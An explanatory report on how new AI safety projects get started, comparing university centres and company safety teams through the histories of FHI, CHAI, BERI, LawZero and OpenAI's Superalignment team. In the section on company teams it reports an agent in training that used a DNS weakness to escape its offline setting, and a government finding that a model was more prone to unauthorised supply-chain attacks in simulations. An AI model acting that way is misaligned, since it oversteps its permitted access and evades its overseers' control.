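# Organisational vehicles for launching new AI safety projects

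## What a safety proposal needs before work can start

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not intend. New projects usually begin as a written proposal by a few people. The proposal becomes a running project when an organisation holds the money, employs the staff and lets them act. The form of that organisation is the project's vehicle. Since 2005, new AI safety projects have used five vehicles: university centres, safety teams inside AI companies, fiscal sponsorship, focused research organisations, and incubators or founder programmes.

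Consider three researchers who have designed a new safety evaluation, a way of finding out whether an AI model hides dangerous abilities from the people who test it. They have a written proposal and no employer willing to run it. Seven things stand between them and the first day of work:

1. a legal body that can accept grants and sign contracts
2. money
3. staff, and visas for those who need them
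4. computing power
5. model access, meaning permission to study an AI model beyond what ordinary customers get
6. authority over the research agenda
7. a way to end the work or hand it to someone else

### The legal body

A safety proposal needs a person or organisation to receive the grant. Some funders pay individuals, and Marius Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, recommends that two to five people try working together for half a year on independent funding before making the arrangement permanent. But an individual grantee signs every contract personally and is liable for it.

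The usual remedy is a corporation, which the law treats as a person separate from its members. It can own money, employ people and enter contracts. An ordinary company can also sell shares to investors, who expect a return. A charity has no shareholders and must spend its money on legally recognised charitable purposes, but it gets tax relief in exchange. To set up a charity in the United States, founders form a corporation under state law, often Delaware's, and then apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, for status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. This status exempts the corporation from federal income tax and normally lets donors deduct their gifts.

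Under the IRS's *Exemption requirements 501(c)(3) organizations*, an exempt organisation may not pass earnings to insiders, make lobbying a substantial part of its work, or take part in election campaigns. The IRS's *Information for organizations applying for tax-exempt status* (2023) lists scientific work, education and "testing for public safety" among the purposes that qualify. Donors cannot deduct gifts to organisations in the public-safety testing category, which matters to AI evaluation groups because the category seems to fit their work. Such a group has good reason to ask a lawyer whether testing AI models would fall there before it describes its work to the IRS.

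How long it takes to set up a 501(c)(3) charity depends mostly on whether a donor is already waiting. In *How to start a 501(c)3 nonprofit as quickly as possible*, Abraham Rowe estimates that the fast route takes about 40 days from idea to a charity with staff on its payroll, while getting the tax status by the ordinary route takes eight to ten months. The fast route requires a donor who will give only to a 501(c)(3) and will withdraw the offer after a set date, because the IRS speeds up an application when a grant depends on it. Even then, in Rowe's experience, the IRS meets the requested date only about 60% of the time. These are the estimates of one practitioner, who has started several charities and watched several dozen applications go through.

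Work can go ahead during the wait. If a new corporation obtains the status within 27 months, the status applies back to the day it was formed. In the meantime, the corporation can open a bank account, hire people and accept many kinds of grant. However, private foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor recommends gifts to charities) find it harder to pay an organisation that does not yet have the status, and our three researchers' most likely funder could easily be one of these.

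A team can avoid founding a legal entity of its own if an existing university, company or charity hosts the project. The host employs the researchers and legally owns the grant.

### Money, people and machines

A new organisation's seed funding is the first substantial money it raises, and its runway is how long it can operate on the money it has. Hobbhahn suggested in 2023 that funders offer small groups $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, to cover salaries, computing, office space and equipment. A team of three would receive $300,000 to $900,000. Funding at this scale exists, but a team still needs an application that a funder finds promising. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see.

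Applicants also spend time looking for funding before they have any money to pay for that time. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) describe how academic researchers become proposal coordinators, budget planners and compliance navigators as well as scientists. They point out that the overhead payments attached to successful grants do not cover the effort spent on failed ones. Universities have offices that handle some of this work, but three people without an employer have to do all of it themselves.

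Hiring adds further delays. Rowe allows two weeks to set up a US payroll and about 30 days for health insurance. A founder without a US social security number must request the organisation's tax number by post or fax, which adds roughly two weeks. Visas are harder, because a foreign researcher commonly needs an established employer as a sponsor, and a group that exists only as a proposal cannot sponsor anyone.

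The computing power an evaluation needs depends on its method. Only sending questions to a commercial model takes little hardware, but examining a model's internal workings or retraining it requires graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing, even though respondents had university backing. The United States has public computing schemes, but about 71% of their users between 2014 and 2023 were researchers at the most research-intensive universities.

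### Model access

For a safety evaluation, the level of access to the model may determine what the project can find out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends the model queries and sees its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and may include the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data. White-box access gives a full view of the model's internal computations. Safeguards on a released product can hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of queries can leave a tester with too few results for a statistically meaningful answer.

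*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Deeper access came through individually negotiated, confidential contracts and depended on the developer's goodwill.

The standing programmes for outside researchers do not close this gap. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), successful applicants normally receive $1,000 in credits for standard models, but no access to unreleased models and no exemption from the usage policy. A team whose method is to provoke dangerous behaviour could therefore trigger enforcement against its account, unless it already works closely with an Anthropic employee who can request an exemption. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes a similar offer of up to $1,000 for publicly available models,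 open to people affiliated with a research organisation and to nonprofits that do research. Our three researchers have neither an affiliation nor a nonprofit, so they could not apply. OpenAI's 2026 safety fellowship adds a stipend, computing support and mentoring, but fellows get no access to internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

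A team does not need permission to study models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves). Anyone with enough hardware can run and inspect them. However, the team must pay for computing power, and it learns about those models rather than the ones about to be released by developers who keep their weights private.

### Authority and endings

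Someone must have final authority over what the team studies and whether it publishes. In an independent charity, this is the board of directors. The IRS expects a board to have at least three people, so the founders may hold a minority of the votes unless they choose its members carefully. In a hosted project, the host ultimately has this authority. Developers that grant access can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information, as Brundage and colleagues note.

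A proposal can easily leave out how the project will end. US charities have to settle part of this at the start, because their founding documents must direct any remaining assets to other charities on dissolution. That clause covers leftover money, but not what happens to the code, the test questions or the staff. Closure is a particular risk for an evaluation method, because AI systems change often enough that results can become misleading within weeks. Without someone to maintain it, the method soon applies only to models that nobody uses.

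### The five vehicles

A university centre is a research group with its own name and funding that is legally part of a university. The university employs the centre's staff, receives its grants, and keeps a share of each grant, called indirect costs, for buildings and administration.

An AI developer employs a company safety team to work on the safety of its own models or of AI in general. A new project on the team begins when the company assigns people and computing power to it.

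In fiscal sponsorship, a charity receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status of its own, usually for a fee. According to Convergence Analysis's *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, the sponsor holds the funds, provides contracts, enables the project to pay salaries and expenses, files the returns and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose. In Britain this is often called fiscal hosting (*How to accelerate your new EA organization*).

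A focused research organisation (FRO) is a time-limited nonprofit with a full-time team that builds one defined tool, dataset or method as a public good.

An incubator or founder programme helps people start organisations through some mix of co-founder matching, advice, workspace, introductions and money. Founders who go through it together are called a cohort. The terms "incubator" and "founder programme" are used loosely. The *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for AI safety founders last updated in March 2026, groups Seldon Lab, a 12-week programme for young companies, with Halcyon Futures, which finds leaders in business, policy and academia and helps them take on ambitious projects.

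A project can move from one of these forms to another. A team might meet in an incubator, spend two years under a fiscal sponsor and then become an independent charity. A project that leaves its host in this way is called a spin-out.

### Four questions for each form

The comparison between the five forms rests on the same four questions throughout:

1. What does the form supply from the first day?
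2. What does it leave to the founders?
3. Who can stop the project?
4. How does the arrangement end?

Founding an independent charity is a useful baseline for comparing vehicles. The founders have a corporation on the first day and, with luck, a bank account a few days later, but they still have to find money, staff, computing power and model access. The board can stop the project, and so in practice can a funder who pays for most of it. The charity has no fixed end date and lasts until the board dissolves it or the money runs out. To justify its fee or the loss of independence, another vehicle must improve on at least one of these points.

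### How projects stall

A project stalls when it fails to start, stops growing, or ends before it delivers what its founders intended. Some projects never start because no funder, host or co-founder commits. Others start with a name, a website and perhaps a small grant, but never get enough money to hire the people the plan assumed. A host can also stop a project that is going well, by withdrawing staff, money or permission. And some projects end when a grant runs out or a founder leaves and nobody takes over the work.

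A project that closes after delivering has not stalled, but a project can also survive for too long. Jonas Vollmer counted mediocre projects that go well enough to keep absorbing talented people among the worst failures, in a discussion Hobbhahn opened in 2022 titled *How many EAs failed in high risk, high reward projects?* ("EAs" are members of effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of the money for AI safety). Vollmer's example was one of Vollmer's own projects, which raised $25 million for charity among poker players. A successor closed it because its prospects were modest compared with what the same people could have done elsewhere.

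### How far to trust the evidence

Most of what is known about these vehicles comes from people who run them or have taken part in them. Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organisations, reported that participants in its 2024–25 pilot thought the programme had sped up their path to founding by about 11 months on average. The participants had to guess how long founding would have taken without the programme, which had introduced some of them to their first funders. One of the three organisations that Catalyze named as promising, Coordinal Research, had wound down by May 2026. Advocates of new organisations are open about their personal interest in the matter. Hobbhahn, who had just founded one, called the 2023 case for more of them "certainly biased", and Ryan Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, declared an "obvious" conflict of interest as a founder.

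Failures are less well documented. One contributor to the 2022 discussion had failed several times, felt strongly reluctant to say so publicly, and suspected that the public record heavily favours survivors. Another had launched an association to work on the alignment of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online. The association had one developer, and by this account YouTube privately acknowledged the problem but declined to act. A third asked for a simple directory of abandoned projects, because people tend to assume that if a project doesn't exist, someone must have already tried it. *EA needs to understand its "failures" better* argues that people who leave because they feel they have failed tend to leave silently. Projects that never started are probably the worst documented, because there is often no organisation to write a post-mortem.

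Evidence on launch vehicles almost entirely lacks comparison groups. The nearest systematic check is of programmes that train individuals for AI safety careers. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports an audit of 17 of these programmes, none of which had published a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants. At least $70 million had gone into such programmes. A similar test of launch vehicles would have to trace the teams that a sponsor or incubator turned away and count how many found another way to start.

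## University centres since 2005

The university centre is the oldest of the five vehicles. It begins with a principal investigator, an academic whom the university allows to hold grants and who is responsible for how the money is spent. The investigator persuades a funder to pay the university. A department then creates the posts and employs staff on the university's terms and pay scales.

A new group based at a university avoids most of the work of founding a charity. The university provides a legal entity, payroll, office space and visa sponsorship from the first day. The founders still have to raise money and find staff. They also need a principal investigator, and if none of them holds an academic post, they have to persuade a professor to take on the role.

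### What a $1 million grant buys

The university keeps part of the grant as indirect costs. Universities usually quote these as a percentage of the research's direct costs, so at a rate of r, a grant of G leaves G / (1 + r) for the research. A $1 million grant would leave about $909,000 at a 10% rate and about $667,000 at 50%. The rate depends on the university and on what the funder agrees to pay.

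If our three researchers each cost $200,000 a year, the middle of Hobbhahn's suggested range, the whole $1 million would fund them for 20 months. An indirect-cost rate of 10% would reduce that to 18 months, and a rate of 50% would reduce it to 13. The true difference is smaller, because Hobbhahn's figure includes office space, which the university supplies, and a charity of their own would have to pay for accounts and payroll.

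Figures for how long universities take to hire someone are hard to find, but Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes in detail what slowed hiring at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Academics from outside the institute sat on the appointment panels, so candidates had to make sense to them as well. Sandberg recalls that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, and could not hire anyone without a conventional academic background. One administrator invented a joke unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number FHI needed to get one small grant paid into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, that is about 26 hours of work.

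### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. The IT entrepreneur James Martin funded it through a gift to Oxford of more than £70 million, then the largest in the university's history. A small portion of the gift paid for a few people for three years, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

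In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it took whatever academic money it could get. An EU project on the ethics of human enhancement supported it from 2006 to 2008. The researchers wrote the papers they had promised and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on systemic risk in insurance, which Sandberg considered useful but not a natural fit for FHI. He concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than a large amount of funding.

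FHI became best known for *Superintelligence*, which grew out of a book on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, which was published in 2014 and became a bestseller. A funder who had paid for a defined product by a set date might well have insisted on the original book. While Bostrom was writing, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers.

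After *Superintelligence*, FHI was no longer short of money. Its researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round and €2 million from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave £1.6 million in 2017, and in 2018 it promised up to £13.3 million. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes this donation as the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The donation included £6 million up front, with further funds earmarked for recruiting staff.

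FHI grew to about 40 staff. It launched a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students, and it let people start subgroups with wide autonomy. Because the university made it practically impossible to fire anyone, FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. This let it take chances on unusual people, but it also made the staff dependent on the faculty's willingness to sign new contracts.

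A large part of the £13.3 million was never spent. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and to the hiring freezes that followed.

### The freeze and the closure

The Faculty of Philosophy froze fundraising and hiring starting in 2020, according to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and adds that FHI could occasionally negotiate an exception.

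The faculty's restrictions soon affected FHI's work. Jan Kulveit, who had led an FHI project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world and had been offered a philanthropic grant. Accepting it would have been too difficult for the university, partly because the money would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. In 2021 FHI's AI governance team, its largest, left to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

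To resolve their difficulties with Oxford, FHI's staff considered giving the management to a chief executive while Bostrom kept control of the research, joining one of the university's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university altogether. They were reluctant to leave because they valued the association with Oxford, and none of the plans succeeded. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university took this badly.

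In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email from 1996 that contained a racist claim about intelligence and a racial slur. The university suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August it concluded that Bostrom did not hold racist views and that the apology was sincere. During the suspension Bostrom could not contact colleagues, and the university would not discuss FHI's future with them because that was a matter for the director. FHI therefore had nobody who could speak for it for most of 2023, its last full year. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

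Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it repeated an earlier statement: "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research". The statement recognised FHI's important contribution and announced the decision to close it, without further explanation. According to Bostrom, whose account Oxford has not contradicted, the university said it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and denied that the email had anything to do with the decision.

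FHI's former staff put more of the blame on the faculty. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and every former employee Ough spoke to believed the faculty had designed the restrictions to throttle their work. Some also blame FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that it constantly did itself serious harm by being uncooperative. The offences were small, such as travelling without a risk assessment or forgetting to cancel a guest's SIM card, which the faculty then had to pay for. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter arguing that Bostrom had put personal research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics.

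Most of this evidence comes from one side. Sandberg worked at FHI and warns that his account is not unbiased, and Ough's article appeared in *Asterisk*, which receives money from FHI's largest funder. But both sides agree that the faculty could not comfortably administer an institute of this kind. FHI had outgrown the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The two sides disagree over whether the faculty was unable or unwilling to cope. Lack of capacity is probably not the whole explanation, because a funder had set aside millions of pounds for FHI staff, and some of that might have paid for administrators.

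The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional institute founded in 2018, lasted a little longer. Ough noted that it had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, and suggested that its work was easier for academics to recognise. It published many papers in philosophy and economics journals, and its researchers also wrote several papers, mostly outside journals, on how to design AI systems that let people shut them down. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, and its closing notice gives no reason.

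Leaving early worked well for the governance team, GovAI, which in 2025 took a record 74 people through its three-month fellowships in London and Washington. Bostrom told Ough that FHI itself should have "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

### Centres at Berkeley and Cambridge

Stuart Russell, a computer science professor and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016) announced a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell already had money from several funders, but most of it was committed or soon would be, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantially more.

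Russell estimated that, with full funding, CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, but the founding grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field. It later renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years, or about $2.4 million a year.

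CHAI turned this money mainly into papers and trained researchers. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) reports 32 papers by student researchers in the year to April 2023. In one project, CHAI researchers and collaborators beat superhuman Go-playing programs with a strategy that would not fool a human player. Four students finished their doctorates and went to Google's AI company DeepMind, a professorship at Carnegie Mellon, a postdoctoral post at Berkeley, and FAR.AI, a new safety research organisation. In the same year, CHAI added three postdoctoral researchers, four affiliated academics and two graduate students. CHAI was still active in 2026, when it invited about 250 people to its annual workshop in California in June (*10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026).

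CHAI may have lasted when FHI did not partly because it produces work that a computer science department already values. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. CHAI's students publish at the main machine-learning conferences, and its director is a senior professor in the department's own field. But this comparison rests on only two centres, in different countries, and CHAI has had the same director throughout, so nobody yet knows how it would fare under another.

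The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started at Cambridge in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh moved from FHI to become its founding executive director, and Sandberg describes it and FHI as sibling institutes with a shared focus and different approaches. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016, with FHI among its partners. This history is useful to founders because the later centres could draw so much on FHI, which had spent years showing that academics could study such risks at all. Cambridge could also start with someone who already knew how to run a centre for studying them.

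### A charity that hires for universities

CHAI had administrative problems of its own. Its first workshop fell outside Berkeley's working hours, and the university had nobody available at short notice to help set it up. A student was maintaining its website. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity incorporated in February 2017 to hire people and buy things on behalf of university groups, sent an event coordinator to the workshop and lent CHAI a web developer. The developer often made changes the same day someone requested them. Unlike the charities that host whole projects, BERI takes over particular tasks while the group stays inside its university.

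In its grant proposal, BERI (2017) explains how this works. Suppose that a centre wants an engineer to reproduce a published AI result in a form its researchers can use:

1. A researcher asks BERI for help. The department does not have to create a post.
2. BERI's executive director consults its advisers on whether the task matters and whether someone else would do it anyway.
3. BERI signs up a contractor for a trial, typically of two months. It may try several people before it finds a good one.
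4. BERI pays the contractor itself, so the payment does not pass through the department.
5. If the trial goes well, BERI offers the contractor a larger project.

The arrangement also solves an incentive problem. A doctoral student who spends six months building reliable software may gain little from it when applying for academic jobs, whereas an engineer who wants to work in industry can show employers the finished product. Founders of focused research organisations later criticised academic labs on similar grounds.

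In July 2017, Open Philanthropy granted BERI the full $403,890 it had requested for a year and a half. Open Philanthropy commented that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on support services. About $162,000 (40%) of the grant was for BERI's core team, and the rest was for contractors working with CHAI. Working through BERI therefore also had considerable overheads, at least in its first months, when it had few clients to share them. A later Open Philanthropy grant of $705,000 over two years included a year of support for machine-learning researchers whom BERI hired to work with CHAI.

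In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 people across its 14 university collaborations, and the 28 who replied were enthusiastic. On average, they estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have gone more slowly or taken more of their own effort. They thought BERI had made 1% of projects slower or harder. These figures probably overstate BERI's value, because it mostly surveyed people it had helped recently and fewer than half replied. But the comments are specific about what the service replaced. One respondent praised help with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible".

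When BERI invited new applications in 2023, its examples of services included equipment, software, food, an Uber account and experts hired for research support. Funders have since begun to split their grants between universities and BERI. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025) records a $775,000 gift to a Berkeley laboratory alongside a separate grant to BERI for the same work. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025) describes two grants totalling $380,800 for a summer research programme. The university received $244,728, leaving about 36% for BERI.

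BERI cannot make or speed up decisions that belong to the university, such as appointing professors or postdoctoral researchers to university posts, admitting doctoral students, moving a centre to a friendlier department, or renewing university contracts. In 2017 BERI was already developing a few small projects with FHI, and FHI's director of research hoped for more help as BERI grew, but outside support could not oblige Oxford to keep FHI open. BERI's help also depends on the university connection, and one survey respondent lost access to it after leaving an organisation.

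### Which projects belong in a centre

A centre suits research that may take years to produce anything, provided its funders are willing to wait. *Superintelligence* is the clearest example of such research. A centre also suits anyone who wants to train doctoral students, since a company or charity can employ researchers but cannot normally award them a PhD. It also gives new ideas more credibility than a new charity could easily provide. FHI's researchers spoke to the British parliament and the United Nations about risks that many people had once treated as a joke, and the university's name presumably helped them get a hearing.

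The choice is harder for our three researchers and their evaluation method. A university affiliation would make them eligible for OpenAI's researcher access programme, but it would not give them access to unreleased models, and most academics have only modest computing power. Their method also needs engineers to keep it up to date as models change. Universities reward this work poorly, and departments hire for it slowly. If the researchers chose a centre, they would do well to find a professor in a computer science department and arrange from the start for a body such as BERI to employ the engineers.

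A university centre is vulnerable if its department loses interest. The director controls the research agenda from day to day, but the department controls the employment contracts, and the centre cannot carry out its agenda without staff. A funder can offer more money, as Open Philanthropy did at Oxford, and still be unable to get anyone hired. A centre can end when its grant runs out, its director leaves or the university closes it. The team can instead spin out while it still has staff and a willing funder, as GovAI did.

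### LawZero leaves the institute

LawZero, the most heavily funded recent project to start alongside academia, developed inside Mila, a Quebec AI institute with close ties to Montreal's universities. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who founded both, launched LawZero as a separate nonprofit in June 2025. Its main project, Scientist AI, is a system intended to monitor AI agents and limit what they do.

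In September 2026 LawZero secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, many times the largest grant FHI ever received. BetaKit reports that LawZero will use the money to expand its international research team, open an office in Berlin and build dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two data-centre companies. A department that needs 308 emails to deposit a small grant would find it difficult to administer all this.

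LawZero, however, has said that it is a nonprofit so that it is "insulated from market and government pressures" that could compromise safety. That is a reason to avoid becoming a company or a government agency, and it includes no criticism of universities. The need to hire engineers and buy computing power at this scale may have mattered as much, but this is inferred from what LawZero is now building. Many of its researchers still have connections to Mila, so it has kept some of the benefits of an academic institute without needing one to approve its hires. Two governments are now paying for its expansion, which will make protection from government pressure harder to guarantee.

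## Safety teams inside AI companies since 2016

Safety teams inside AI companies date from around 2016, when researchers at Google and OpenAI joined academics in publishing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of practical questions about how AI systems can go wrong. The teams work largely on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and on testing whether models are dangerous. A team at one of the largest AI developers can use the company's engineers and computing infrastructure from the start, while LawZero is raising hundreds of millions of dollars to acquire similar resources.

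A safety team inside a company does not need its own charity, bank account or grant. The company pays the salaries and can sponsor visas. In return, it normally owns the code and the results, and it decides what the team may publish.

### From proposal to team

The people behind a proposal have to work at the company before they can persuade it to assign resources to their idea. Our three researchers would apply for jobs individually. The company might hire only one of them, and might assign that person to something else.

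People starting a safety project inside a company would next need a sponsor, a senior person who can argue for the project when managers divide up staff and machines. The sponsor has to win headcount, which is permission to fill a set number of posts. A company can staff a project faster than a university can because it can transfer existing employees. When OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023, it moved in its existing alignment researchers, took others from elsewhere in the company and advertised for more.

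Managers allocate computing power separately and keep revisiting the decision. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects. A company team may not know how much computing power it will have in three months, whereas a university centre with a five-year grant knows roughly what it can spend in its third year.

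A team that wants to change products also needs a place in the release process, the tests and approvals that a model goes through before customers can use it. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that in 2025 a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judged which safeguards a model needed. A team without a place in this process can still do research, but it has to persuade the product teams to use that research.

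### What only a developer can supply

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how much employees can see that outsiders cannot. The company was training an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, on an internal research model. The agent was supposed to work offline, but it used a weakness in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

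Outside testers could not have caught this, because the model was still in training. They do study released models, sometimes usefully. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in simulations that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains, but the institute cannot halt a training run at OpenAI.

Company researchers can also use far more computing power than most academics have or than standing access programmes offer to outsiders. A company team that finds a fault in a model works for the only organisation that can retrain the model or cancel its release. An outside team can write a paper about the same fault, but depends on the developer to act.

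However, the company owns all of this and decides how much a safety team gets, as OpenAI's best-known safety team learned within a year.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The usual alignment methods depend on people judging a model's behaviour, and OpenAI expected these methods to fail once people could no longer tell whether the behaviour was good.

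The team's plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. This had three parts:

1. Train the automated researcher, using other AI systems to help people evaluate work that is too difficult for them to judge alone.
2. Check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
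3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

The team began with strong backing from OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

As worded, the promise covered a fixed quantity of computing power, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company bought more chips. OpenAI dedicated the computing power to superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so other teams' usage may have counted towards it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. At 5% a year, the team should have received about 4% of the July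 2023 total in its ten months of existence. If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in that time and still been on schedule.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%, and that its allocation came out of the ordinary quarterly budget. OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

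The team also lost its sponsor. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. According to Kahn's sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure computing power. Five of the sources said access became worse after this, while another said the problems had been there from the beginning.

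Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike publicly. They thanked him and said that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. The approach they described emphasised testing models in development much more than theoretical work about future ones. They may sincerely have thought this a better use of the chips, and a company is entitled to change its research strategy, but OpenAI had used a four-year plan to recruit people.

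Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back vested shares from former staff who criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this clause and was removing it. The sources may well have had grievances, but six people agreed on the main point, Leike supported it under his own name, and OpenAI has not published figures that contradict them.

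OpenAI promised its Superalignment team computing power in a blog post. A grant agreement would at least have specified an amount and a payment schedule. The team also had no legal existence separate from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI continued to do safety work after Superalignment, but kept changing who did it. The Preparedness team, set up in late 2023, assessed catastrophic risks from new models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post the following spring to become a self-described "intern" on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams and put decisions about it under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership rotates every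 year.

A smaller team at OpenAI advised on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Brundage was later lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. In early 2026 OpenAI closed its mission alignment team and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite its name, the team promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone.

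The latest reorganisation was at OpenAI in July 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving amid wider leadership changes. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quoted Mark Chen, the chief research officer, as saying the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, instead described it as part of a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams.

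Safety staff who work alongside the people training a model can raise problems while they are still easy to fix, but they report to an executive who is also responsible for producing the model. OpenAI has a check above that level, a board committee on safety and security. Sam Altman left the committee in 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, then chaired it.

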